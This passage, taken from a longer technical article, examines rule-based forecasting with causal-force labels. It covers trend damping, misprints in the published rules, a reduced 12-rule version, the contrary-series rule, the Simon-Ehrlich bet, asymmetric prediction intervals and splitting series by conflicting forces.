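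Damping has its largest effect on series that grow very fast. If a series has quadrupled every year, the undamped six-year forecast is 4⁶ = 4,096 times the last value. With 5% damping, the exponent shrinks by 5% each year, so growth in the second year is 4 to the power of 0.95, or 3.73-fold. The six exponents add up to 5.30, so the series grows about 1,550-fold over the six years. With 40% damping, they add up to only 2.38, and growth is about 27-fold.

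| Years ahead | No damping | 5% | 40% | 40%, shrinking the whole slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 15 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 64 | 52 | 15 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 256 | 171 | 20 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 530 | 24 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 1,548 | 27 | 1.9 |

The last column comes from an alternative reading of rule 95, in which the program shrinks the slope and then multiplies it by the number of years, rather than shrinking each yearly step and adding up the results. Collopy and Armstrong's example, which multiplies the trend by 0.95 at two years and 0.9025 at three, fits both readings. But with 40% damping, the alternative makes the forecast peak in year two and then fall, although every method in the combination has a rising trend. Damping should flatten a trend without reversing it, so adding up the shrunken steps is the more plausible reading. At the original 5%, the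 alternative would not turn the forecast down for 20 years, so the ambiguity was easy to miss in six-year tests.

### What "unknown" does to the forecast

The 5% figure is the 1992 value for unknown forces. The 40% figure comes from *An Application of Rule-based Forecasting to a Situation Lacking Domain Knowledge* (2000), in which Adya, Collopy and colleagues describe how they prepared RBF for the M3-Competition, a successor to the M-Competition with 3,003 series. Several series were described only as "Sales", so the researchers entered "unknown" for all of them and retuned the rules for unknown forces. Most of the improvement came from raising the damping in rule 89 from 5% to 40% for annual data. They chose 10% per period for quarterly data and 3% for monthly data.

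Over a full year, 10% a quarter reduces the yearly slope by 34%, and 3% a month reduces it by 31%. All three settings therefore imply that an unexplained trend loses roughly a third or more of its strength each year. At 40% a year, the quadrupling series could not exceed 32 times its last value at any horizon.

This damping is much heavier than usual, equivalent to a φ of 0.6 in damped-trend smoothing, which is well below the recommended minimum. Adya and colleagues noticed that Holt's method did better than RBF over the first few quarters or months, and suspected that the heavy damping was responsible. For smooth quarterly and monthly series with consistent trends, they added a rule that gives Holt's method all the starting trend weight.

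For most economic series, raising the damping from 5% to 40% has a noticeable but not dramatic effect. A series growing at 5% a year would rise by 34% over six years without damping, by 29.5% with the 1992 setting and by 12% with the M3 setting. For the quadrupling series, the M3 setting reduces the forecast by a factor of 150 compared with no damping. Labeling such a series "unknown" under the M3 setting amounts to forecasting that growth will almost stop within a few years, even if the analyst meant only to withhold judgment.

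Adya and colleagues arrived at the 40% by applying "unknown" to every series, including many that an informed analyst would have labelled "growth" or "decay". The figure therefore reflects the best damping for a mixture of series that nobody had examined. It may be wrong for a series that an expert has examined and found to have strong factors on both sides.

The next table combines the damping with the trend weights. The series has quadrupled every year for at least seven years, so R² is 1 and all three trend methods give the same slope. Only the random walk's weight and the damping therefore matter.

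| Label | Weight on random walk | Damping | Growth over six years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth | 0% | 0% | 4,096-fold |
| Unknown, 1992 | 5% | 5% | 1,070-fold |
| Decay, 1992 | 15% | 10% | 250-fold |
| Unknown, M3 | 5% | 40% | 23-fold |

Even with a decay label, the program forecasts 250-fold growth, because it can only average the trends it has and none of them points down. It can shrink a rising trend but can reverse it only if the label is "regressing". Rule 88 then calculates a new slope from the current level towards the mean and gives it 80% of the weight.

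In Armstrong, Adya and Collopy's summary, a series gets "heavy weight on random walk with strong damping" when both its trends run against the causal forces, but the printed weights are much milder. An analyst who is confident that a rising series will fall should not expect the 1992 rules to forecast the fall.

The M3 setting also puts the labels in the wrong order. "Unknown" now gives a lower forecast than "decay", even though "decay" means the analyst expects the series to decline. This did no harm in the M3-Competition, where every series had the same label. Anyone who uses all the labels should keep the 1992 damping or retune the other rules as well.

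### Blending the two models

The last four rules control how fast the forecast moves from the short-range model, which supplies the entire first-year forecast, to the long-range model. Rule 96 sets the blend period, *B*, to six years for annual data. Collopy and Armstrong assumed that causal forces would have significantly affected most series by then.

Rule 97, the standard blend, applies if the two models' trends have the same direction or the forces are unknown. Otherwise, the forecast moves to the long-range model quickly if the forces support that model (rule 98) and slowly if they support the short-range model (rule 99).

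There is a slip in the printed formula for the standard blend. The long-range share at *h* years is

1 − (100/B) × (1 + B − h)/100

which simplifies to (h − 1)/B. In year six this is 5/6, but Collopy and Armstrong's explanation of the rule has the long-range model reaching 100% in that year. Dividing by B − 1 instead would give shares of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100%, as intended.

The leftover sixth matters because only the long-range model is damped. For a series growing at 5% a year with unknown forces and M3 damping, the slip raises the six-year forecast by about 3%. For the quadrupling series, it raises growth from 23-fold to 51-fold if the program blends the logarithms, and to about 470-fold if the program first converts the two forecasts back to ordinary units. Collopy and Armstrong do not specify which method to use.

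### How far to trust the printed rules

Rules 34 and 35 also seem to contain misprints. Rule 34 should move the estimated level towards the last observation when the forces point that way, and rule 35 should move it away when they do not. Both formulas change the level by 0.3 times the absolute difference between observation and level, measured in standard deviations. The absolute value makes rule 34 move the level the wrong way when the forces are decay, and rule 35 when they are growth. Removing it corrects the direction in both.

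The size of the adjustment is also implausible, because it is a number of standard deviations added to a level in the series' own units. If the series is in logarithms, an observation one standard deviation above the level would raise the level by 35%, however small the standard deviation. Collopy and Armstrong used logarithms for 83% of their series and would surely have noticed jumps that large, so their program probably did something different.

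Two smaller problems are easier to resolve. Rule 23 is meant for smooth series but requires a coefficient of variation above 0.9, which would indicate a very rough one. The matching rule for the level uses R², and rule 23 presumably should too. For regressing forces, rule 88 divides the distance to the mean by the number of years left in the return to the mean. The printed limit requires the return to be more than half complete, which makes the yearly steps larger. The stated purpose is caution, so the inequality is probably reversed.

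Monica Adya found errors of this kind when she rewrote the program in another language. In *Corrections to rule-based forecasting*, Adya (2000) corrected ten of the 99 rules and found no noticeable improvement in accuracy on some of the original data. According to Adya and colleagues, six of the errors were only in the printed rules and the other four only in the program. They don't list the ten rules, so it is unclear whether these include the problems described above. The corrected rule base that Adya put online is a better starting point for a new program than the 1992 appendix. The corrections' small effect on the original series is only limited reassurance for much faster-growing series, where an error in the blend can double the forecast or worse.

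The numbers in the rules are also less precise than they look. Armstrong, Adya and Collopy describe an expert who wanted to reduce the trend by a "fair amount" if its recent movements were irregular. They began with 25% a year, tried values from 15% to 35% on 18 series, and adjusted the figure in whichever direction improved accuracy, while staying close to 25%. They also tried an automatic search for the best weights, which improved the fit to the tuning data but often produced rules that made no sense or did worse on new series. Some rules applied to none of the 126 series, so their numbers come from judgment alone.

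### Twelve rules for use by hand

Ninety-nine rules are too many to apply without a computer. Adya and colleagues made the first large cut, to 64 rules, by dropping Brown's method and the rules for its constants. They transferred the weight on Brown's method to Holt's. They described the loss of accuracy on 36 test series as slight. The six-year MdAPE rose only from 12.9% to 13.9%, but the one-year GMRAE rose substantially, from 0.49 to 0.66.

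Adya and Lusk (2013), in *Rule Based Forecasting [RBF]*, went further and reduced the rule base to 12 rules that a person could apply by hand. Each separately chose about 15 essential rules, then they settled their differences and had one of RBF's original developers review the list. Four of the 12 rules adjust the level and eight adjust the trend. The user still has to clean the data first and apply one of the old blending rules at the end.

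| Starting weights | Random walk | Regression | Holt's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short-range level | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Short-range trend | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Long-range level | 33% | 33% | 34% |
| Long-range trend | 0% | 60% | 40% |

In Adya and Lusk's worked example, the random walk gives a level of 24,980, regression gives 32,874 and Holt's method gives 28,002. Combining them with the starting weights gives a short-range level of 27,768. Because the series has a sudden jump in level, rule 29 moves 10 percentage points of weight from Holt's method to the random walk, which lowers the combined level to 27,465.

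Adya and Lusk attribute these starting weights to the 1992 study, but the weights don't match its printed rules. The 1992 short-range trend gives the random walk no weight, so with Brown's share passed to Holt's, regression would have 20% and Holt's 80%. Starting with 40% on the random walk removes two-fifths of the trend before any rule applies. Adya and Lusk's example for rule 40 also subtracts 5 points from a regression weight of 40%, but their table gives 20%. In the long-range level, the adjustment for an unstable recent trend subtracts 42 points from Holt's weight, which is only 34%, so a user has to stop at zero, as in the original rules.

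A more important difference is that none of the short version's 12 rules damps the trend. For the quadrupling series, the long-range model forecasts six-year growth of about 1,780-fold with an "unknown" label and 1,180-fold with "decay". The short version is therefore a poor choice for a fast-growing series unless the user adds damping.

Adya and Lusk tested the rules in 2009 with 24 graduate students in a forecasting course in Germany. Each student forecast one set of M-Competition series with the 12 rules and a different set with a 65-rule version, on consecutive days and in varying order. Before the course began, the students had forecast three series in 45 minutes using whatever method they liked, usually extending a line by eye.

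| Forecasts | MdAPE | Median RAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students before the course | 14.1% | 1.08 |
| Students with 65 rules | 11.9% | 0.84 |
| Students with 12 rules | 11.7% | 0.88 |
| Program with 65 rules | 6.4% | 0.79 |
| Original 1992 program | 8.7% | 0.55 |

The students did about equally well with 12 rules as with 65. The difference in accuracy was far from statistically significant, although a trial with 24 students could easily miss a modest difference. Most students using 12 rules finished within the morning session, while everyone using 65 also needed the afternoon. The extra 53 rules seem to make forecasting by hand slower without making it more accurate.

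The improvement over the students' first attempts is harder to attribute to the rules, because by the time the students used them, they had taken a course in forecasting and had up to six hours for the task. A comparison with students who took the course but did not use the rules would have separated these effects. With the rules, the students' errors were only 12% to 16% smaller than those of a no-change forecast, as measured by the median RAE.

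The program made about half the students' percentage error with the same 65 rules, although its results cover slightly fewer series. Much of the students' error therefore probably came from how they applied the rules, not from the rules themselves, which is a good reason to use software. In *Forecasting Methods in Audit Analytical Procedures*, Bern (2019) built a spreadsheet program around the 12 rules for auditors, who compare a client's accounts with forecasts from past figures. Auditors who had used it before needed less than ten minutes per forecast. *The Reduced Rules Rule Based Forecasting Decision Support System* (Bern and Lusk, 2020) describes a version that is free to download.

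Bern confirmed that the program's forecasts matched those an expert produced by hand, which checks the code but not the weights. He pointed out that nobody has shown the weights to be optimal, and proposed re-estimating them by machine learning on a large collection of time series. Someone would first have to assign a causal-force label to each series.

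## Ignoring trends that run against the forces

A forecaster can use causal forces without running a rule base. Armstrong, Adya and Collopy propose not extrapolating a trend that runs against the causal forces, a rule that works with any method that estimates a trend. They call a series with such a trend contrary. In the rule's simplest form, the forecast for every future year is the last observation.

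To apply the rule, the forecaster labels the series, runs Holt's method in ordinary software and compares the direction of the trend with that of the forces. The table shows these steps for five invented series, assuming for simplicity that Holt's level equals the last value.

| Series | Label | Last value | Yearly trend | Forces push | Holt's forecast, 6 years | Forecast with the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
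| Unit sales | Growth | 120 | +5 | Up | 150 | 150 |
| Unit sales | Growth | 120 | −5 | Up | 90 | 120 |
| Unit production cost | Decay | 40 | +2 | Down | 52 | 40 |
| Inventory, % of sales | Opposing | 18 | +1 | Down | 24 | 18 |
| Inventory, % of sales | Opposing | 18 | −1 | Up | 12 | 18 |

Opposing forces always run against the trend, so an opposing series gets a no-change forecast whether it has been rising or falling. A regressing series is contrary if its trend moves away from the mean. A supporting series is never contrary, and the rule does not apply to unknown forces because they have no direction.

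The simple rule is blunter than the full rule base. For the quadrupling series with a decay label, it forecasts no growth, while the full rule base shifts only some of the weight and still forecasts rapid growth. Neither forecasts a decline, so a forecaster who expects forces strong enough to reverse a trend, such as new regulation of an industry, has to estimate the decline in some other way.

In *Golden rule of forecasting*, Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015) restate the rule as damping the trend heavily towards the no-change forecast. They suggest asking three or more experts for a label and using the majority's choice. They also warn against damping a long, consistent trend that strong and lasting forces support.

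### The test on M-Competition series

Armstrong and Collopy first tried the rule on the 126 annual series they had labelled. They sorted the series by whether Holt's trend agreed with the label, then compared Holt's method with the random walk in each group. The table gives the GMRAE, so values below 1 mean Holt's method was more accurate. For the last column, they added up each method's errors over all six years before taking the ratio.

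| Trend and forces | Series | 1 year | 6 years | Cumulative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consistent | 84 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Contrary | 20 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Forces unidentified | 22 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Holt's method had errors about half as large as the random walk's on the consistent series but 10% larger on the contrary ones. It also did well when the forces were unidentified, so an "unknown" label is not a good reason to drop a trend altogether.

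For the contrary series, Armstrong and Collopy also reported that replacing Holt's method with the random walk cut the MdAPE from 8.3% to 6.8% at one year and from 19.9% to 11.9% at six years, reductions of 18% and 40%.

The 40% reduction is less certain than it looks because the six-year results conflict. At that horizon, where the rule should help most, the MdAPE strongly favours the random walk, but the GMRAE of 0.90 slightly favours Holt's method. The measures can disagree because the two methods' median errors may come from different series, whereas the GMRAE compares the methods on each series first. With only 20 series, a few unusual ones could also change either figure substantially. Armstrong and Collopy recommended the median RAE for small samples but did not report it here.

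A program could also look for doubtful trends without labels, by checking whether a series' recent trend contradicts its basic one. Armstrong, Adya and Collopy did this for 126 annual series, treating all the forces as unknown. The cumulative error of Holt's method was 40% below the random walk's on the 109 series whose two trends agreed, and 8% below it on the other 17. Holt's method was therefore still slightly better than the random walk when the trends conflicted, but it did worse than the random walk on the series identified by the labels. This suggests that the labels add information, though the groups are small enough that the difference could be chance.

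### Four more data sets

Armstrong and Collopy then turned to four other collections:

- annual data on the ten Chinese epidemics
- annual unit sales from Schnaars's collection, for the products whose forces they could identify
- quarterly numbers of US Navy personnel in nine pay grades
- 22 annual economic and demographic series, known as the Weatherhead data after the business school that collected them

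They fitted Holt's method to the early part of each series, made forecasts, added one more period of data and repeated the process until the series ended. The table shows the MdAPE for contrary forecasts only. The long range is 18 quarters for the Navy data and six years for the other data.

| Data set | One-step forecasts | Holt's | Random walk | Long-range forecasts | Holt's | Random walk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
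| Chinese epidemics | 121 | 27.7% | 25.0% | 95 | 133.0% | 71.8% |
| Unit product sales | 60 | 9.3% | 7.6% | 32 | 28.1% | 18.0% |
| Navy personnel | 688 | 4.0% | 3.2% | 535 | 20.1% | 12.8% |
| Weatherhead | 74 | 5.5% | 4.4% | 61 | 35.6% | 16.2% |

The random walk was more accurate in all eight comparisons. On average across the data sets, it reduced the error by 17% for forecasts one step ahead and by 43% for long-range forecasts. Armstrong and Collopy found every difference statistically significant, but successive forecasts from one series share most of their data, so the tests overstate the certainty. For example, the 688 Navy forecasts come from nine series.

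These reductions apply only to the forecasts that the rule changes. In the product sales, Weatherhead and M-Competition data, about a fifth of the forecasts were contrary, and their long-range errors fell by 36%, 55% and 41%, an average of 44%. The other four-fifths are unchanged, so the average reduction over all forecasts is 0.44 × 0.20, or about 9%. The same calculation for one-year forecasts gives less than 4%. For comparison, Armstrong and Collopy put the gain from averaging two extrapolation methods at roughly 7%.

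Armstrong and Collopy defined every Navy forecast as contrary, so the Navy data do not really test the rule. They treated personnel numbers as a kind of inventory, subject to opposing forces. They expected growth forces to matter too but had no information about them. The random walk beat Holt's method for Navy personnel, but without a second group of forecasts for comparison, this result cannot show that labels identify which trends to ignore.

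The epidemics have a similar problem, because Armstrong and Collopy classified them by changes in slope rather than by a prior judgment about the forces.

Leaving out both data sets slightly raises the average reductions, to 19% at one step and 46% at long range, so the result does not depend on them. But the averages then come from 134 one-step and 93 long-range forecasts.

For these four data sets, Armstrong and Collopy also left out the results for consistent forecasts. If the random walk had beaten Holt's method on those as well, the labels would deserve no credit. This is plausible because Holt's method extrapolates every trend at full strength. *Is there a Golden Rule?* (Fildes and Petropoulos, 2015) compared several methods on 998 monthly series from the M3-Competition. On the seasonal and trending series, only damped-trend smoothing and ARIMA beat a seasonally adjusted no-change forecast,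 while the seasonal version of Holt's method did not. The M-Competition test is smaller but more informative about labels because it covers both consistent and contrary series.

Damped-trend smoothing would have been a stronger benchmark than Holt's method. With φ = 0.9, damping removes about 30% of a wrong trend's effect six years ahead, while the contrary-series rule removes all of it. Armstrong and Collopy did not compare the two. Armstrong, Green and Graefe later searched for experimental evidence on their 28 guidelines and listed only the 1993 study for this one. Fildes and Petropoulos accepted much of the general advice but called the evidence on many of the guidelines "slight" and the suggested error reductions "highly uncertain".

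### The Simon-Ehrlich bet

The best-known illustration of the rule is a bet about metal prices. Paul Ehrlich, a biologist, expected population growth to make natural resources scarce and expensive. Julian Simon, an economist, challenged him in 1980 to choose any raw materials and bet that their prices would rise. Ehrlich chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and bet $200 on each over ten years. By 1990 all five were cheaper after inflation, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

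Armstrong, Adya and Collopy label resource prices "decay", citing better prospecting and extraction, cheaper energy and transport, new substitutes and freer trade. The five prices had been rising before the bet, so their recent trends were contrary to the label. Holt's method extrapolated those trends and forecast sharply higher prices. For each of the five metals, RBF forecast a rise at first, then a fall as the long-run downward trend took over. But Armstrong, Adya and Collopy produced these forecasts about a decade after Simon had won the bet, so they knew the outcome when they chose the label.

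The result also depends on the starting year. *Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) reran the bet over all 99 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of them, with an average return of 12.8%. The decade from 1980 was among his 15 worst. He would also have won 59.5% of the 25-year periods. The ten-year periods overlap heavily and cover only about 11 separate decades, so the 61.6% is weak evidence that prices usually rise, but it shows that Simon's victory was far from assured.

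Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, analysed the bet as a financial investment and estimated from simulations that Ehrlich would win 63% of the time.

In *Luck or insight?*, Pooley and Tupy (2020) defended Simon by measuring prices in the hours a blue-collar worker would need to work to buy the metals. On this measure, Simon wins 54.2% of the ten-year periods. The original bet would have lapsed if the United States had been at war when it ended, and when Pooley and Tupy removed the war years, Simon's share rose to 69.9%. But the bet was about inflation-adjusted prices. If wages rise fast enough, a metal can take fewer hours of work to buy even while its real price goes up.

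Long-run data give little support to a "decay" label. *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (Our World in Data, 2025) describes the real prices of the five metals as fluctuating around a fairly steady level since 1900. A broader index of 42 commodities rose 41% in real terms between 1900 and 2023, or 0.28% a year (Jacks, 2024, *From boom to bust*). *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* (Kirchner, 2025) considers this modest rise closer to Simon's view than to Ehrlich's, and notes that the winner depends on the period and the commodities chosen.

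"Regressing" may be the better label. Simon argued that when a material's price jumps, people use less of it, look for new supplies, develop substitutes and recycle. He expected the price to end up lower than before the jump, but the long-run data look more like a return to the old level. If prices in 1980 were above that level, the rising trend ran against the forces under either label, and the forecaster should not have extrapolated it.

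Ehrlich, however, would have chosen "growth", because he thought a growing population would use up the supply. The rising trend is consistent with that label, so the forecaster extrapolates it. The contrary-series rule cannot settle Simon and Ehrlich's disagreement about the forces.

The reruns also do not test the rule, because they count how often prices rose from any starting year. A proper test would compare Holt's forecasts with no-change forecasts, using only starting years in which prices had been rising.

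### Lopsided prediction intervals

Labels may also help forecasters judge whether a forecast is more likely to be too high or too low. A prediction interval is a range that should contain the actual value with a stated probability, often 95%. For Holt's method in the M-Competition, 33.1% of the actual values six years ahead were above the 95% interval and 8.8% were below it, when about 2.5% should have been on each side.

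Much of this imbalance arises because the method adds a fixed amount each year to series that grow by percentages. Armstrong and Collopy (2001), in *Identification of Asymmetric Prediction Intervals through Causal Forces*, therefore measured errors in logarithms, which made the errors roughly symmetric overall. They expected contrary series to be an exception, with actual values tending to differ from the forecast in the direction of the forces.

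The researchers used 18 annual M-Competition series and 26 Weatherhead series, with labels from their earlier work. They made about 4,000 forecasts with Holt's method for one to six years ahead. Of these, 671 from 20 series were contrary.

| Label | Data | Contrary forecasts | Series | Errors on the expected side, 1 year | 6 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth | M-Competition | 63 | 4 | 73% | 89% |
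| Growth | Weatherhead | 172 | 8 | 74% | 89% |
| Decay | Weatherhead | 157 | 5 | 68% | 100% |
| Opposing | M-Competition | 162 | 2 | 56% | 77% |
| Opposing | Weatherhead | 117 | 1 | 82% | 88% |
| All | Both | 671 | 20 | 69% | 89% |

Across all horizons, 81% of the errors were on the expected side. They were often large, with forecasts a median of 20% too low for contrary growth series and 26% too high for contrary decay series. Armstrong and Collopy acknowledge that their significance tests overstate the evidence because the forecasts are not independent.

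A wrong trend can put forecast errors on the expected side even if the forces have no effect. Suppose sales are 100, the label is growth and Holt's method forecasts 80. If sales stay at 100, they exceed the forecast, as expected under a growth label, although they have not grown.

Armstrong and Collopy replaced the 225 contrary M-Competition forecasts with random-walk (no-change) forecasts, and the errors became only slightly more symmetric. These series therefore tended to move in the direction of the forces, which suggests that a no-change forecast is still too cautious. But 162 of the 225 contrary forecasts came from just two opposing series.

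Armstrong and Collopy also checked whether hindsight had influenced their labels. Eight other people labelled the 18 M-Competition series from their names, without seeing the data or knowing the period. The group's most common label matched Armstrong and Collopy's for 13 of the series. This makes it less likely that the labels depended on hindsight, at least for series with informative names.

For a contrary series, Armstrong and Collopy suggest dropping the trend, building a symmetric interval in logarithms and shifting it in the direction of the forces. For a growth series, they propose raising both limits by about 20%. If the last value is 100, a 20% shift changes an interval of 80 to 125 into one of 96 to 150. In their example, French car production, some actual values were above the original upper limit, and a 20% higher limit would have included all of them.

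The 20% is a rough guess because it is the median bias of Holt's forecasts, and dropping the trend should already remove some of that bias. It also combines all six horizons, although errors were more one-sided at six years than at one, so a shift that grows with the horizon would make more sense. Armstrong and Collopy counted errors on each side of the forecast but did not test how many actual values fell outside the original or shifted intervals.

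## Splitting a series when its forces conflict

The contrary-series rule needs a label with a direction, but some series have strong forces pushing both ways. Armstrong, Adya and Collopy give the example of deaths on UK roads. More driving pushes the number up, while safer cars and roads push it down. Labeling the series "growth" or "decay" ignores one of these forces. "Unknown" may be correct for the net effect, but it leaves out what the analyst knows about the direction of each force.

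The solution is to split the series into parts that each have one force:

road deaths = distance driven × deaths per kilometre driven

Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum (2005), in *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, call a series "complex" when its causal forces conflict. An analyst can split such a series into parts, such as one with growth forces and one with decay forces. The French inventory series could be split into a price level and a sales volume, which both have growth forces, and a ratio of stocks to sales, which has opposing or regressing forces.

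### The procedure

1. Write an identity, an equation that is true by definition, in which the parts multiply or add up to the whole.
2. Label each part. If a part still has conflicting forces, split it again or try another identity.
3. Withhold some recent data and check that each part can be forecast at least as accurately as the whole. If not, forecast the whole directly.
4. Extrapolate each part separately.
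5. Multiply or add the forecasts to get the whole.

An invented country has these figures:

| Year | Distance driven (billion km) | Deaths per billion km | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 76 | 70.6 | 5,366 |
| 2 | 82 | 67.8 | 5,560 |
| 3 | 88 | 65.1 | 5,729 |
| 4 | 94 | 62.5 | 5,875 |
| 5 | 100 | 60.0 | 6,000 |

A straight line fitted to the deaths rises by 158 a year and reaches about 7,600 in year 15. If the parts pass the test in step 3, each can be forecast separately. Distance has grown by 6 billion km every year, so an additive trend takes it to 160 billion km in year 15. The death rate has fallen by about 4% a year, so a multiplicative trend takes it to about 40 deaths per billion km. Multiplying the two gives a forecast of 160 × 40 = 6,400 deaths. This forecast peaks in year 13 and then falls. A straight line or a constant growth rate fitted to the deaths alone could not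 rise and then fall.

The difference of 1,200 deaths comes entirely from using different forms of trend. If the analyst had fitted constant percentage trends to both parts and to the whole, by regression on logarithms, the forecast would have been the same with or without splitting. The logarithm of deaths is the sum of the parts' logarithms, so its slope is the sum of their slopes, and both methods give just under 8,000 deaths. The random walk also gives the same forecast either way. Splitting helps only if the analyst then treats the parts differently from the whole. In RBF, the labels are one reason for different treatment, because the program would damp the trend of the whole series when its forces are unknown but would not apply that damping to parts with clear labels.

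Combining a split with the contrary-series rule can leave out growth that the forecast should include. Suppose a fuel crisis had reduced driving for two years, leaving distance at 100 billion km with a falling trend. Because that trend contradicts the growth label, the analyst ignores it and holds distance at 100 billion km, while the death rate continues down to 40 per billion km. The forecast is then 4,000 deaths, a third below the current figure. Holding distance constant is cautious for that series, but it leaves no upward trend to offset the falling death rate. The long-run trend in distance would be a better choice if the crisis is likely to pass.

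### How errors combine

If the forecasts of two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 times the actual value, or 44% too high. With three parts, the error would be 73%. Errors in opposite directions largely cancel, since 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. Sums are safer than products because two parts that are each 20% too high give a total that is also 20% too high.

When the errors are independent, the typical percentage error of a product is roughly √(a² + b²), where *a* and *b* are the typical percentage errors of the parts. Step 3 is therefore too lenient. Suppose the direct forecast of deaths typically misses by 8% over the withheld years, and the forecasts of distance and the death rate by 7% each. Both parts pass, but their product would typically miss by about 9.9%, which is worse than the direct forecast.

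A safer check is to multiply the parts' forecasts for the withheld years and compare the product with the direct forecast. This also accounts for errors that offset each other. For example, if heavy traffic slows cars down and makes crashes less deadly, years with more driving than expected will tend to have a lower death rate than expected. The product could then be more accurate than either part's forecast.

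### The test on UK road data

Armstrong, Adya and Collopy show the split with data from 1949 to 1967. In a ten-year forecast made from 1967, the recombined parts came closer to the actual number of deaths than a direct extrapolation did. A single forecast is only an illustration, so they also report results from many starting years and from two related series, road injuries and road accidents.

Collopy and Armstrong first checked how well they could forecast each whole series and each of its parts. Splitting reduced the error by 16% for the 150 forecasts where this check supported it, but raised the error by 42% for the other 75.

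If the errors in the two groups were of similar size, splitting every time would have raised the average error by about 3%, while splitting only when the check favoured it would have lowered it by about 11%. A forecaster who skips the check may therefore do better not to split at all.

The 225 forecasts are a smaller sample than they seem because they come from only three series. An even split gives 75 per series, exactly the number that 12 successive starting years produce with horizons of up to ten years. Two whole series therefore probably passed the check and one failed, so the 42% may describe a single series. The three series also measure closely related things. If the researchers divided all of them by traffic volume, one good or bad traffic forecast would have affected all three results.

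Some independent evidence supports choosing a method by its accuracy on withheld data. Fildes and Petropoulos selected the 224 monthly series on which ARIMA had been the most accurate method in a validation period. On later data from the same series, ARIMA still performed very well, especially at short horizons. But damped-trend smoothing did about as well, so a method's past success only roughly predicted whether it would beat the alternatives.

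### The 2005 study

Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum extended the test to 12 annual series on automobile accidents, airline accidents, personal computer sales, airline revenues and cigarette production. The series ranged in length from 16 years (airline revenues) to 56 years (highway safety). The researchers made 800 forecasts, one to ten years ahead, adding a year of data each time.

They expected splitting to work under four conditions, which the abstract in the *International Journal of Forecasting* lists:

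- Uncertainty about the series is high.
- The forecaster knows enough about the subject to identify different forces for two or more parts.
- Those forces imply trends in different directions.
- Each part can be forecast more accurately than the whole.

The fourth condition is stricter than the earlier advice, which only required the parts to be forecast as accurately as the whole. Armstrong, Green and Graefe describe two ways the researchers checked it. One compared forecast errors over a trial period, and the other compared how widely each series scattered around its trend line, relative to its size. The second check is a substitute for use when a series is too short to set aside data for a trial, and it is weaker because it measures only past fit.

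Splitting reduced the MdAPE by more than half for the nine series that met the conditions wholly or partly, but made little difference for the three that met none of them.

The table shows a natural way to split each kind of series. These are illustrations, and the study's own identities may differ.

| Series | Part with growth forces | Part with decay forces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Airline accidents | Distance flown | Accidents per kilometre |
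| Personal computer sales, in money | Computers sold | Price per computer |
| Airline revenues | Passenger-kilometres | Revenue per passenger-kilometre |
| Cigarette production | Population | Cigarettes produced per person |

The same reasoning applies to airline accidents as to road deaths, but the annual count can be small and erratic, and dividing it by distance flown does not remove the randomness. The accident rate may therefore be as hard to forecast as the count.

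Computer sales are a more promising case, because units and prices can both have strong trends. If unit sales grow by 20% a year and prices fall by 15%, revenue grows by only 2% (1.20 × 0.85 = 1.02). A small change in either trend could turn this growth into a decline, and the revenue series alone would not show which trend had changed. Spending on AI computing has a similar structure.

The causal-force label for a component series can become outdated, just as the label for the whole series can. For example, cigarette production per person had growth forces while smoking was spreading and decay forces once health warnings and taxes took effect.

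### How much the results can support

A reduction of more than half is far larger than the 16% in the UK road data, and the 42% increase did not recur in the three unsuitable series. Both sets of results indicate that the conditions matter, but the size of the effect differs widely between them. There are too few unsuitable series, three in one study and perhaps one in the other, to tell how harmful a bad split usually is.

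The 12 series cover only five subjects, so they provide less evidence than 12 unrelated series would. The group of nine also mixes series that fully met the conditions with series that partly met them, so a forecaster whose series meets only some of the conditions can't tell whether to expect the full benefit.

The two studies may also share data. Armstrong, Green and Graefe count 575 forecasts in the 2005 study, 225 fewer than the number in its abstract. The missing forecasts could be those for the three unsuitable series, but the earlier UK test also had 225 forecasts, so the 2005 study may have reused the UK series.

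Armstrong, Green and Graefe put the gain for the nine suitable series at 60%, measured by the median RAE, and say that the 56% printed in the original paper was a typing error. Their checklist of forecasting guidelines lists the same 60% as the gain from splitting by causal forces, based on nine comparisons. These are evidently the nine suitable series, so the figure applies only to series that meet the conditions for splitting, not to all complex series. Armstrong and his colleagues also write that they found no study in which following a guideline harmed accuracy. The UK road data are consistent with that statement only if the guideline includes checking the parts first.

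Independent evidence is scarce. IDEAS, an index of economics papers, lists only five works that cite the preprint of the 2005 study. Armstrong wrote or co-wrote two of them, and judging by their titles, none of the five appears to be a replication.

More studies have tested other kinds of splitting. Tessier and Armstrong (2015), in *Decomposition of Time-Series by Level and Change*, cite 16 earlier studies in which splitting improved accuracy, with an average error reduction of 35% in the eight that measured it. Many of these splits did not involve conflicting forces. Armstrong, Green and Graefe describe one of these studies, in which Dangerfield and Morris (1992) paired monthly M-Competition series and forecast each pair's total. Adding separate forecasts of the two series was more accurate than forecasting the total directly for 74% of the 15,753 pairs. This supports splitting sums, but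 it is weak evidence about splitting products, where errors multiply.

Experiments on human estimates are a closer comparison because they involve multiplying parts. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) reanalysed two published studies in which people estimated quantities either directly or by multiplying parts. Splitting improved accuracy for nine problems with extreme and uncertain values but not for the other six. A further experiment with 280 people confirmed that splitting helped when values were extreme and uncertain. This fits the condition that uncertainty should be high, although guessing an unfamiliar quantity by judgement is a different task from extending a known series with a program.

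### Choosing the identity

A forecaster can split any series in countless ways, because every quantity equals *X* times the quantity per unit of *X*. For example, road deaths equal the number of umbrellas sold times road deaths per umbrella sold, but this split is useless because umbrella sales have no bearing on road safety.

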